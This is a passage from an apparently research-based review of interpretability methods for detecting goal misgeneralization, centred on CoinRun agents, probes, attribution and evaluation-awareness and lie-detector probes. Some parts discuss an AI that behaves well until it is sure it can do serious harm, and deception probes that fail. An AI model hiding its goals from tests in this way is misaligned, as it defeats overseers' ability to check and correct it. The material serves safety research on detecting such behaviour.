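The other method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), is the commercial one that Armstrong and colleagues tested on CoinRun. Their agent first trained on ordinary levels. It then explored 50 levels in which the coin had been moved. It mostly went right, received no reward, and saved what it saw in the first 50 steps of each level. ACE used these observations to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for taking the coin. A person could tell which was which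 from one typical image for each, and chose the coin function. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on moved-coin levels with that function as its reward.

Armstrong and colleagues report that this agent took the coin in 71.70% of 50,000 new levels, compared with 59.13% for the ordinary agent. A "prudent" version, which pursued the average of the two candidates and needed no human choice, took it in 65.42%. The first agent also went back for the coin in the level where the ordinary one had kept jumping against the wall. This is good evidence that the goal changed, but it is harder to tell how completely, because the comparison didn't include an agent trained with real rewards on moved-coin levels.

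Both methods depend on how often the two features disagree in the unlabelled data. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, varied this rate from 10% to 100% on six sets of images and text. DivDis did best at 50%. ACE requires its user to specify a minimum rate. With the minimum set at 50%, ACE beat the other methods when the true rate was at least that high but did poorly when it was lower. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* also found that methods of this type are highly sensitive to the data distribution. Daniels and colleagues warn that classifiers may learn to disagree about something irrelevant. For example, two classifiers could disagree about the colour of the sky while neither distinguishes the coin from the end of the level.

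More importantly, neither method shows what an existing agent has learned. Both create new candidates and need data in which the features are no longer perfectly correlated. Daniels and colleagues chose this approach partly because they think interpretability is still far from reliable at predicting behaviour in new settings.

### Whether internal evidence would persuade anyone

People who work on AI safety disagree about how valuable it would be to find, from training levels alone, that an agent was pursuing the end of the level.

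Marks thinks that work on internals is most useful where behaviour can't reveal the problem. If a fault is easy to observe, he advises first trying to collect better data and retrain, which is usually a simpler fix. For CoinRun this would mean adding a few levels with the coin elsewhere. But sometimes the necessary data are hard or impossible to collect. One of his examples is a pneumonia classifier trained on X-rays in which all the sick patients come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another. It may learn to recognise the hospital, and separating the two features could require moving sick patients. A more worrying example is an AI system that behaves well until it is certain of an opportunity to do serious harm. Its developers might be unable to fake such an opportunity convincingly, in which case the system will pass every test they can run.

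Marks is most hopeful about cases where the bad network has to compute something that a good one doesn't need. For example, a system that reports whether a diamond is safe shouldn't have to consider whether someone has tampered with the cameras. The coin and the end of the level are a less favourable case, because an agent could detect both whichever one it pursues.

The main argument against relying on internal evidence comes from *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, an April 2025 essay by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. ("Misalignment" here means that an AI system has goals its developers didn't intend.) Greenblatt asks whether evidence could persuade decision-makers to do something costly, such as withdrawing a system from use. He imagines a tool that detects from a network's internals that a proposed action would have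 terrible consequences, though no human can understand how. He doubts that this would prompt a strong response, even if the tool had excellent theoretical and experimental support.

Greenblatt still sees uses for internal methods. They could help researchers find an input on which the system does something plainly bad, or help explain bad behaviour that has already been discovered. Developers who trust a detector could use it to test ways of removing the problem. He also accepts that internal evidence might convince people if it had proved good at predicting behaviour.

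Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a more hopeful view. He wrote the same month that the opacity of AI systems makes it hard to find definitive evidence of danger and to rally support for addressing it. He expects that seeing inside them much more clearly will be necessary. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argues in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* against counting on interpretability as a highly reliable safeguard.

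Rohin Shah, lead author on *Goal Misgeneralization*, objected in the discussion of Greenblatt's essay that he expects researchers who understand a mechanism to be able to use it to produce behavioural evidence. He points to an image classifier that people could get to label a picture of a whale as a shark by adding a baseball. The objection is convincing for CoinRun. Someone who traced the agent's output to the wall would know to move the coin, and the resulting video would persuade people who had never heard of attribution.

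This argument is less convincing when developers can't construct a test that would reveal the system's goal, and those are the cases where Marks most wants internal methods. Another participant in the discussion compared this to medicine, where doctors sometimes act on abnormal brain recordings in patients with no outward symptoms. They do so because similar recordings have preceded illness in many other patients. A method for reading goals from a network's internals would need a similar record of correct predictions, starting with networks whose behaviour researchers can still check.

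## Can a probe trained on the training data tell the two features apart?

Suppose a researcher runs the CoinRun agent on ordinary levels, records its activations, and trains one probe to predict whether the character is near the coin and another to predict whether it is near the end of the level. The two probes will be identical, because the coin is always at the end of these levels and every frame therefore has the same label for both features. Comparing the probes' accuracy in each layer can't show which goal the agent learned.

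### One probe with two names

Let h₁, …, hₙ be the activations on n training frames. Let cᵢ be 1 if the character is near the coin in frame i and 0 otherwise, and let eᵢ be the same for the spot at the end of the level. Let A be any procedure, including its settings and random seed, that takes a list of activations paired with labels and returns a trained probe.

1. The coin is always at the end of the level, so cᵢ = eᵢ for every i.
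2. The list (h₁, c₁), …, (hₙ, cₙ) is therefore the same as the list (h₁, e₁), …, (hₙ, eₙ).
3. A returns the same probe whenever it receives the same list, so the "coin" probe and the "level end" probe are the same.

The list doesn't include the words "coin" and "level end", and the researcher adds one of them afterwards. This is true for any kind of probe, layer or amount of training data. Testing the probe on more ordinary levels doesn't help either, because the labels agree there too, so its accuracy is the same under both names.

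How the probe responds when only one feature is present depends on the activations and the training procedure, so we can't predict it from the proof alone. In the earlier two-number network, whose training activations are (0, 0) or (1, 3), a linear probe has to fit the same examples as the network's own readout. Gradient descent from zero therefore gives it the weights (0.1, 0.3), which have the smallest norm (the length of the weight vector) of any that fit. Even if a researcher named this probe "coin", it would output 0.1 for the coin alone and 0.9 for the level end alone.

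The labels did not cause this result. If the earlier layers had represented the level end with 1/3 instead of 3, the smallest-norm probe would have been (0.9, 0.3), with an output of 0.9 for the coin alone and 0.1 for the level end alone. Routine choices in fitting the probe also change the result. Many researchers first rescale every activation to have the same mean and spread, and the probe then gives 0.5 for either feature alone. Others use the lasso, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute sizes. With the original 3, it gives (0, 1/3), so the probe ignores the first number. If the two numbers had been equally large, the penalty would have been the same whichever one the probe used. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites an older result that the lasso selects arbitrarily from groups of correlated features, and infers that the neurons it picks out may not be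 a unique set.

### A few exceptions may not be enough

In CoinRun, the labels "coin on the screen" and "wall on the screen" do differ in a few frames of each level. One might hope that these frames would teach a coin probe to ignore the wall, especially if the activations contain a feature that identifies coins perfectly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can fail. Their lemma concerns a linear probe for some concept, and it makes these assumptions:

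- The activations are fixed and divide cleanly into z_p, the features that change when the concept changes, and z_m, the rest.
- A linear probe that uses only z_p can classify every training example correctly.
- Consider the best such probe, and the examples nearest its boundary. On those examples, some linear function of z_m also gives the right labels.
- Training maximises the margin, which is the distance from the probe's boundary to the nearest example. The activations are centred at zero, so the probe needs no constant term.

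Under these assumptions, the trained probe gives some weight to z_m, even though this doesn't improve its accuracy. The margin condition is realistic because linear probes are usually trained with logistic regression, which approaches the maximum-margin solution when it can separate the data perfectly.

The proof starts from the probe that uses only z_p and tilts it by a small angle θ towards z_m, keeping the length of the weight vector the same. The tilt multiplies the contribution of z_p by cos θ, which is about 1 − θ²/2, and adds a contribution from z_m proportional to sin θ, which is about θ. When θ is small, θ is much larger than θ²/2, so the nearest examples end up farther from the boundary. Examples that were already farther away stay beyond the old margin if the tilt is small enough. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin, so training favors it.

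Suppose a layer has one number for the coin and another for the wall, each positive when its object is on the screen and negative otherwise. The activations are (1, 0.5) when both are on the screen, (−1, −0.5) when neither is, and (3, −0.5) in a few frames where only the coin is. A probe with weights (1, 0) classifies every frame correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe with weights (0.8, 0.4) does too, and its margin is about 1.12, the largest possible. If the agent later reached a wall with no coin and its activations were (−1, 3), the second probe would output 0.4 and wrongly classify the frame as containing a coin.

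The frames with only a coin made no difference here because they were far from the boundary on the correct side. A single harder frame, at (1, −0.5), would have reduced the wall's weight to zero. Kumar, Tan and Sharma also prove that when z_p is a single number, the probe uses z_m only if z_m gives the right labels on the examples nearest the boundary. So it matters which examples break the correlation, as well as how many.

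They then dropped these assumptions and tested ordinary text classifiers. In one experiment, the task was to detect whether one sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never" and "nothing". They varied κ, the share of examples on which the task label and the concept label agree. κ is 0.5 when the labels are unrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated.

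They trained a classifier only on sentences without negation words, so that it wouldn't learn the concept, and then trained probes for negation on its activations. At a κ of 0.5, the probe was right about half the time, the correct result for a network without the concept. Its accuracy rose at higher values of κ because it could use the network's features for contradiction instead. In another test, where the activations did contain the concept, accuracy started at about 94.5% and rose with κ. At a κ of 1, as in CoinRun, a probe for negation could be as accurate as the network's features for contradiction allow, even if the network didn't represent negation.

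### Deleting a feature to see whether it matters

Researchers often want to know whether a network uses a concept, which is closer to the question about CoinRun. One test, amnesic probing, deletes the concept from the activations and checks whether the network gets worse at its task. The deletion uses null-space removal, which repeats two steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept, with weights w.
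2. Remove from every activation vector z the part that lies along w, so that z becomes z − (w·z / ‖w‖²) w.

The first probe can no longer read anything from the new activations. A second probe may still find traces of the concept, so the researcher trains one and removes its direction too. In amnesic probing, if the network's accuracy falls after enough rounds, the researcher concludes that the network was using the concept.

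Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove that repeatedly training a probe for a concept and deleting what it finds can damage a network that never used the concept. Under their lemma's assumptions, the first probe gives some weight to the main-task features, z_m, so the first deletion either mixes them with the concept's features or damages only them. Later rounds can't undo this. Each further round generally shrinks the activations, and enough rounds can remove everything the network needs for its task.

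With perfect correlation, a single round of deletion invalidates the test. In the two-number network, the "coin" probe has weights (0.1, 0.3), and deleting that direction turns (1, 3) into (0, 0). All three earlier readouts then output 0 on every training example. Someone using amnesic probing would conclude that all three networks used the coin, including the one that ignored it. Since the same probe could equally be named "level end", they would also conclude that all three used the level end.

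The deletion also changes the activations for the level end alone, from (0, 3) to (−0.9, 0.3). The network with readout (1, 0) responded only to the coin, so it output 0 there before the deletion. It now outputs −0.9, so a deletion meant to remove the coin has made this network sensitive to the end of the level.

The same thing happened in experiments. The three researchers applied null-space removal to classifiers trained not to use the concept, so removing it should have left them unharmed. On the contradiction task, accuracy fell to the level of guessing at every κ they tried above 0.5. On two tasks with Twitter posts, it fell below 60%. Stopping the removal early didn't solve the problem. In a synthetic task, a classifier had to detect number words, and the concept to remove was sentence length. With κ at 0.8, at the round where the classifier's accuracy dropped, a change in length moved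 its predicted probability by about 25%, more than before the removal began.

These results count against deletion based on a probe trained on correlated data. They don't show that deletion fails when the researcher has the right direction. Other edits that use probe directions also depend on having the right one.

### Information that a network has but doesn't use

Even a probe that responded only to the coin would not reveal the agent's goal. Any probe works equally well on all three networks in the two-number example, because they differ only in their readouts. The probe can show that information about the coin is available, but not whether later layers use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, draws the same distinction between what a probe can decode and what the network depends on.

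In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) compared sentence-processing networks whose task required a grammatical property, such as the tense of the verb or whether the subject was plural, with networks whose task did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both groups, so high probe accuracy did not show that a network used the property.

Some information is easy to decode from a network because it was already easy to read in the input. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) count a representation as learned only if an equally simple function can't extract the same information from the raw input. They also note that probing studies typically add interventions to test whether a representation affects the output. A coin is visible in a CoinRun frame, so a probe could plausibly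 find traces of it even in an agent that ignores coins.

If a layer contained no information about the coin, the layers that depend on it could not use the coin, and the researcher could rule out one of the two goals. A probe's failure does not prove that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form too complicated for the probe. Perfect correlation is a worse problem because the "coin" probe will succeed as long as the layer still represents the end of the level, even if the layer has discarded the coin.

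### Where the separating information comes from

The shared labels don't contain the information needed to separate the two features, so any remedy has to add it. A good way to judge a remedy is to look for where it gets that information.

Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, can't tell the two features apart. They test for a different problem, that a powerful probe may learn the labels by itself instead of finding them in the activations. The researcher gives each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and trains a second probe to predict it. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic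 Structure* (2020) objects that a simple lookup table solves such tasks, and *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random labels depended partly on the network as well as on the probe. Even a perfect control task wouldn't help here, because "coin" and "level end" give the same accuracy on the real labels and share the same control task, so their selectivity is equal.

Unsupervised methods search for important directions in the activations without using labels. For example, principal component analysis finds the direction along which the activations vary most. On (0, 0) and (1, 3), this is (1, 3), the same direction as the smallest-norm probe. Using no labels avoids giving the direction a misleading name, but someone still has to work out what it represents, and they can't do that from the training examples.

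Information about position is more promising. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied probes for 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars, in an image classifier called ResNet50. For each object, they collected images without it that the ordinary probe had wrongly flagged, then trained a second probe to tell these apart from other images without the object. The second probes were never trained on a correct example of their object, yet they averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the real objects, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two kinds of probe also had similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction). Some of that similarity is unsurprising, since the first probe's mistakes were used to train the second. But pictures of the directions also showed background features, such as roads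 for cars and water for boats.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues got better results with masks, which mark the object's pixels. They trained probes to draw positive evidence only from those pixels, and these probes relied less on the background. In CoinRun, masks drawn on ordinary training frames could separate a coin detector from a wall detector without anyone moving a coin. Masks would not help with the yellow gem, whose colour and shape share the same pixels, and they would not show which detector the agent uses to decide where to go.

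Most other remedies train the probe on different data, in which one feature sometimes appears without the other. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) describes a close parallel to the coin and the level end. Several groups had trained probes to detect whether a language model represents that someone is testing it. Their test questions usually came from benchmarks, with a rigid format such as multiple choice, while their examples of ordinary use were casual requests. Devbunova trained one probe on data of this kind and another on data that included tests and ordinary use in both formats. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

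| Probe's training data | Benchmark tests | Casual tests | Casual requests | Requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and format coincide | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Purpose and format vary separately | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe was nearly perfect on data like its training data, but it had learned the format. The second probe's results show that the activations also contained something that separated the test prompts from the requests when the format did not. It is less certain that this was the prompt's purpose, because Devbunova took the casual tests from a single collection of dialogues and checked the second probe on other parts of the same four datasets. The probe could therefore have learned to recognise where the prompts came from.

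*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) matches the two groups of prompts more closely, using 16 pairs that are alike in style, length and topic and differ only in wording that suggests a test or ordinary use. The separating information then comes from that wording, and Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that the probe's direction depends heavily on it. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text. Directions from the same pair but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while the average for different pairs was only 0.37. Depending on the pair, larger models in one family could seem more or less aware of being tested.

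Probes meant to detect lies have the same problem. *Position* (2026) reports that deception probes often raise false alarms on open sarcasm, or when a model recites a deceptive line as an actor would. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for the features that such probes had learned instead of truth. One candidate was compliance with instructions. In one test example, the model must add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

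They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true answer above a false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means the probe gets every pair backwards. On the language model Llama 3.3 70B, every earlier probe but one scored below 0.4 on the compliance test, and several scored below 0.1. The exception scored 0.956 on that test but 0 on another. One of the failed probes used principal component analysis to find its direction from statements that followed instructions to be honest or untruthful. It needed no true and false labels, but compliance and honesty were still mixed together in its data.

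Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe on simple facts, adding examples in which the instructions required a false answer. It scored 1.0 on the compliance test and did well on all their other tests. They had designed the training data with those tests in mind, so the result mainly shows that researchers can break a correlation they know about. Correlations that nobody has listed are harder to deal with. On another language model, Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe passed all three of their tests for known confusions almost perfectly. But when the model was playing a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and the true and false answers followed the same prompt, that probe scored only 0.171. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that it was probably tracking another feature they had not identified.

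## What did looking inside CoinRun agents show?

Attribution doesn't use labels, so it avoids the problem that makes the "coin" and "level end" probes identical. It works from the network's own calculations and can give the coin and the wall different amounts of credit even if they always appear together. *Understanding RL Vision* applied it to a CoinRun agent in 2020, a year before Koch and colleagues published their moved-coin test. The researchers used only ordinary levels and didn't know how the agent would behave if the coin moved. Their results show what someone trying to identify the agent's goal would have seen, although that wasn't their aim.

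### Attribution on ordinary levels

The agent's network has five convolutional layers, which detect the same patterns everywhere in the image, followed by a few layers that combine the results. The last layer outputs the value and a score for each of nine actions. CoinRun rewards only the coin, so the value estimates the agent's chance of completing the level, reduced slightly for each step it will take. The researchers focused on the third convolutional layer because they found features in the other layers much harder to interpret.

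They used a method called integrated gradients. Let a be the layer's activations for some image, and let F(a) be the value that the later layers compute from them. The contribution of one activation, aᵢ, is

aᵢ × (average of ∂F/∂aᵢ as all the activations grow from 0 to a)

To approximate the average, the researchers scaled the activations to 10%, 20%, and so on up to 100% of their actual size. At each step they measured how fast the value would change with aᵢ. The contributions add up to F(a) − F(0). If F is a weighted sum, each contribution is the activation times its weight, as in the earlier two-number network.

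This gives a separate contribution for each of the layer's 32 channels (pattern detectors) at every position in the image. The researchers then reduced the channels to a handful of features using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers with a few recurring patterns. They named each feature after the parts of the game images that activated it most.

One analysis used four features, which corresponded to saws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or an enemy moving right. Coins usually raised the value and enemies usually lowered it. Once, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for one step, apparently because the network misidentified a yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin.

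The researchers also checked whether some of these features affected the agent's behavior. They changed the weights so that the next layer no longer received the saw feature. The agent then died on saws in 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, while its other failures hardly changed. When they instead made saws invisible to the original agent, it died on them in 32.20% of levels, so the network must have had other ways to detect saws. They made the same kind of edit for enemies moving left, but not for coins.

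In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a post about the first moved-coin experiments, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) report that they ran this same network on levels with the coin moved. The agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, except when it bumped into the coin by accident. Someone who tried to read the agent's goal from the four features would probably have concluded, incorrectly, that it was the coin, since one feature responded to coins and none to walls.

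### Predicting reward and choosing actions

The attribution method can distinguish the coin from the wall because they occupy different positions. *Understanding RL Vision* mentions that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, which might explain why some attributions had an unexpected sign. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Attribution would distinguish these two networks even though the total is the same.

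The coin and the wall are harder to separate in a hidden layer than in the image. Each position in the third convolutional layer depends on a patch of 24 by 24 pixels, more than a third of the image's width. Since the coin is close to the wall, an activation at the coin's position may depend partly on the wall. The yellow-brown shape that the network mistook for a coin was also next to a wall.

A more serious problem is that the value output doesn't control the agent. The training algorithm uses it to calculate whether an action turned out better than expected, but the agent chooses actions from the nine action scores. Deleting the value output after training wouldn't change how the agent plays.

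The coin also helps predict reward whichever goal the agent has. On ordinary levels, an agent that only runs right will soon collect any coin that comes into view, so an accurate estimate of its future reward should rise when the coin appears. We would therefore expect positive attribution to the coin both in an agent that seeks coins and in one that only runs right.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, provide some evidence that the two outputs benefit from different information. They trained agents on Procgen, a collection of games that includes a later version of CoinRun, and compared networks whose two outputs share layers with networks that have separate layers for each output. The separate layers for choosing actions contained 23% more information about which action the agent had just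 taken than the shared layers did, and the separate layers for estimating value contained 48% less than the shared layers. This evidence is indirect because the CoinRun network in *Understanding RL Vision* shares every layer except the last.

The researchers could have applied integrated gradients to the score for moving right instead of the value, since the method works for any output. This would have been more relevant, but it might still not have shown which goal the agent learned. An agent that runs right by default does so whatever the image contains, so its preference for moving right could be present even when all the layer's activations are zero. That part of the score is F(0), which integrated gradients doesn't divide among the features. As jbkjr and Langosco point out, "move right" doesn't correspond to a simple feature of the image the way "go to the coin" does.

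*Understanding RL Vision* also proposes the hypothesis that researchers will be able to interpret a network's features at some level of abstraction if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level. Two researchers judged features from networks trained on different numbers of game levels, and on average they could interpret about 20% of the features after training on 100 levels and 84% after 100,000. The article calls the hypothesis highly unproven, partly because these judgements were subjective. CoinRun varies the layout of objects, but ordinary training always puts the coin at the end of the level. If the hypothesis is right, the features that distinguish the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end may be among the hardest to interpret.

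### The same tools with the coin moved

jbkjr and Langosco had seen the network run past coins and wanted to know whether coins still affected its value estimate. They applied the tools from *Understanding RL Vision* to levels with the coin moved. The coin generally no longer had positive attribution. When they extracted features again from these levels, several features included coins, mixed with saws or coloured ground, but none seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings. They considered this inconclusive. Tracking the value estimate through one episode gave a clearer result. The estimate rose far more as the agent approached the right-hand wall than in response to the coin.

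Jacob Hilton, main author of *Understanding RL Vision*, agreed in the comments that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. But he raised several problems with the analysis of its internals.

Hilton's main concern was that jbkjr and Langosco had used the moved-coin levels both to choose which features to examine and to measure their attribution. The extraction method favours features that contribute a lot to the value. Suppose a moved coin adds 0.2 percentage points to the value, while saws and walls each change it by several points. With only a few features available, the method would use them for the saws and walls, and could miss the coin's small contribution. Hilton suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and then measuring their attribution on levels with the coin moved, which would show whether the original coin feature still had some effect.

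Even if the coin's attribution did fall, the drop could have two causes. The earlier layers might respond less to a coin in an unusual place, which would mean the network partly fails to recognise it. Or the later layers might give the same response less importance, which would mean the network recognises the coin but no longer treats it as a sign of reward. An activation of 3 with an average sensitivity of 1 contributes 3, and that contribution falls to 1 if either the activation falls to 1 or the sensitivity falls to one third. Hilton expected a mixture of both causes and suggested checking.

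He also warned against naming features from the images that activate them most. Coins may appear in most of a feature's strongest examples even if they contribute only a little to its activation. In his article, one feature's examples all contained saws, though the feature often responded to platforms without saws.

Finally, the coin's position wasn't the only thing that had changed in the moved-coin levels. The network came from the original version of CoinRun, which paints two grey squares in the corner of each image to show the agent's speed, but the moved-coin levels came from the Procgen version, which leaves them out. The missing squares could matter because the network has no memory and reads its speed from them, and because its coin feature also responded to one of them when the agent was running right at full speed.

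### Maps that favoured the wall

The 2022 study by Langosco and colleagues includes a simpler analysis of their own agent, on both ordinary levels and levels with the coin moved. For individual images, they calculated how fast the agent's value estimate would change with each pixel and mapped these attributions. On both kinds of level, the end wall had large attribution, while the coin, enemies and saws did only occasionally.

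The maps from ordinary levels are the closest any of these studies came to getting the right answer from training data alone. Langosco and colleagues concluded from them only that the wall appeared more important than the coin, which might still matter somewhat. This fits the agent's behavior, since it runs past moved coins, but they already knew that when they made the maps. Saws sometimes seemed to raise the value, which made the signs of the attributions hard to interpret, so they considered only the sizes. Blurring the maps could also weaken the signal from the small coin more than the signal from the tall wall, so the maps may make the coin look less important than it is.

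They found stronger evidence by comparing the average value across 950 images, with and without a visible coin, at different stages of a level. The value was much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. This comparison separates the coin from its usual place, so it doesn't meet the condition of using only ordinary levels.

Even a correct reading of the value would have suggested the wrong goal. In the test with an end wall that the agent could pass through, the value was highest just left of the wall. This suggests that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, but it ran straight through.

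Heatmaps like these have long been a popular way to explain game-playing agents. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used them and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They recommended using heatmaps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by changing the game. Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, made heatmaps for five CoinRun agents and reported that one gradually focused on platform edges and collectibles. The study didn't move the coin to test whether this focus reflected an interest in it.

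Predicting the agent's goal in advance was still an open problem after the 2022 study. *200 COP in MI*, Neel Nanda's list of open problems in reinforcement learning interpretability, includes building on the techniques in *Understanding RL Vision* to predict that a CoinRun agent will pursue the wrong goal.

### A helper that read the agent's features

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) wanted an agent trained on ordinary levels to ask for help when it met something unfamiliar, such as a coin in the middle of a level. Whenever it asked, an expert agent that had trained with moved coins chose its next action.

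At first, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take. It rarely asked near a misplaced coin and asked most often at the far right wall. Trinh and colleagues suggest that it may have realised there was no coin there. A simpler explanation is that ordinary levels end when the agent takes the coin, so it had little experience of being at the wall with the game still running.

They then trained two helper policies on levels with the coin moved. At every step, a helper chose whether the original agent or the expert would act. One helper received the raw image as input, and the other received only the activations in the penultimate layer of the original agent's policy, the last layer before its action scores. The table shows how often each helper chose the expert.

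| What the helper saw | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's activations | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The first helper called on the expert only when the coin was present. The second seemed to ignore the coin and call on the expert near ledges instead. That was a good strategy because many of the moved coins were on ledges. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's activations don't represent the coin at all.

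If this is right, it would explain why the agent ignores coins, since it chooses its actions from that layer. But the helper's behaviour is weak evidence for such a strong claim, because the helper was rewarded for getting coins, not for reporting whether it could detect them. It may have relied on ledges because they were easier to use, even if the activations also contained some information about the coin. Both helpers did better than the expert alone, so the ledge strategy was clearly effective.

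The helper that saw the image also had an advantage unrelated to coins, because it could learn to extract whatever it needed from the pixels, while the other could use only the information kept in the original agent's activations. A follow-up study, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), found that including the raw observations led to better helpers in 15 of 19 environments. The study included CoinRun, but it varied the difficulty of the levels, not the position of the coin. A gap between the two kinds of helper is therefore common and doesn't show that a particular object is missing from the activations.

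The inference also has a little behavioural evidence against it, because the ordinary agents in Langosco and colleagues' study seemed weakly drawn to moved coins.

### Does the network represent the coin?

*Understanding RL Vision* found a feature for coins, while Trinh and colleagues concluded that their agent had no representation of them. The network in *Understanding RL Vision* computes its value and action scores from the same 512 activations, so if the coin affects the value, it must affect at least some of those activations. This means we can't fully explain the different results by saying that the network detects coins in an early layer and discards the information before choosing an action. The weights that produce the action scores could still ignore the coin's effect on the activations.

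The two agents may differ. The network in *Understanding RL Vision* was simplified to make it easier to interpret and trained for about 2 billion steps on the original CoinRun, with the speed squares. Trinh and colleagues trained theirs on the Procgen version. Alternatively, both networks may detect a coin mainly when it is next to a wall. The coin feature would then look convincing on ordinary levels and largely disappear when the coin moved, which would fit the features that jbkjr and Langosco found.

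A direct test would train a probe to detect coins from one network's activations, using levels where the coin and the wall appear independently. The examples with and without coins should contain similar ledges, so that the probe couldn't detect ledges instead. Testing several layers would show where any information about the coin was lost. If the probe detected moved coins in the penultimate layer, the inference by Trinh and colleagues would be wrong for that network, though the probe couldn't show whether the agent used the information. If the probe succeeded only when the coin was beside a wall, that would suggest the network had learned to detect the coin and wall together.

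## Have internals observed only on training data predicted which rule a network follows?

Nobody predicted the CoinRun agent's goal from its internals before seeing it run past a coin. Smaller networks with simpler tasks have been easier to predict. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of networks on data that fitted two rules equally well. They then used patterns inside each network, recorded only on such data, to predict which rule it would follow on inputs where the rules gave different answers.

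### Two rules for parentheses

The main task was to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. For a string of n characters, let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first j characters.

- Under the counting rule, a string is valid if o(n) = c(n), so it has as many opening parentheses as closing ones.
- The nesting rule also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j, so the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones at any point.

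| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Kind of string |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | valid | valid | training |
| `()))` | invalid | invalid | training |
| `())(` | valid | invalid | test only |

The training set had 200,000 different strings of up to 40 characters, half of them valid, and the two rules agreed on every one. The test set had 1,000 strings like the last one in the table.

Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The networks had one, two or three layers, with two or four attention heads per layer, and differed in their random seeds and in the strength of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. All reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind as those in training.

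The networks split into groups on the test strings. One group accepted nearly everything, as the counting rule requires, and another rejected most strings, as the nesting rule requires. A third, smaller group, described below, did neither. Sixty-six networks accepted every test string, but only 28 rejected at least 90% of them, and just three rejected them all. Depth mattered a lot, since no single-layer network learned nesting. Chance also mattered, as it did for the maze agents that preferred different objects. Changing only the random seed could shift the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points.

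### Attention that tracks nesting

Each network gives its answer at a marker after the last parenthesis. There, every attention head assigns each earlier character a weight that determines how much information the head takes from it. Li and colleagues looked for a relationship between these weights and the nesting rule.

They call a character a violation if closing parentheses outnumber opening ones up to and including it (o(j) < c(j)). In `())(`, only the third character is a violation. A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold on its attention weights separates the violations from the other characters. In this example, weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1 would meet that condition, as would 0.3, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.3. A head is hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other characters.

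Researchers can find such heads without any test strings, because many invalid training strings contain violations. Both rules reject `()))`, but a head may still treat its last two characters differently from its first two. The counting rule needs only the totals, so a head that tracks violations suggests the network is computing something only the nesting rule requires. Marks is most hopeful about internal methods in cases like this, whereas CoinRun offers no such clue.

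Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on training-type strings rejected more than half of the test strings. Only 68% of the networks that rejected more than half had such a head. Finding one is therefore good evidence that a network learned nesting, but not finding one is much weaker evidence that it learned counting.

The 96% would be less impressive if nearly all of these networks had learned nesting anyway. A fairer measure is how often a method ranks a network that learned nesting above one that didn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues calculated this for networks they had left out when fitting their predictors. In one version they left out 120 networks at random, and in the other, all 30 that shared a particular depth and weight decay.

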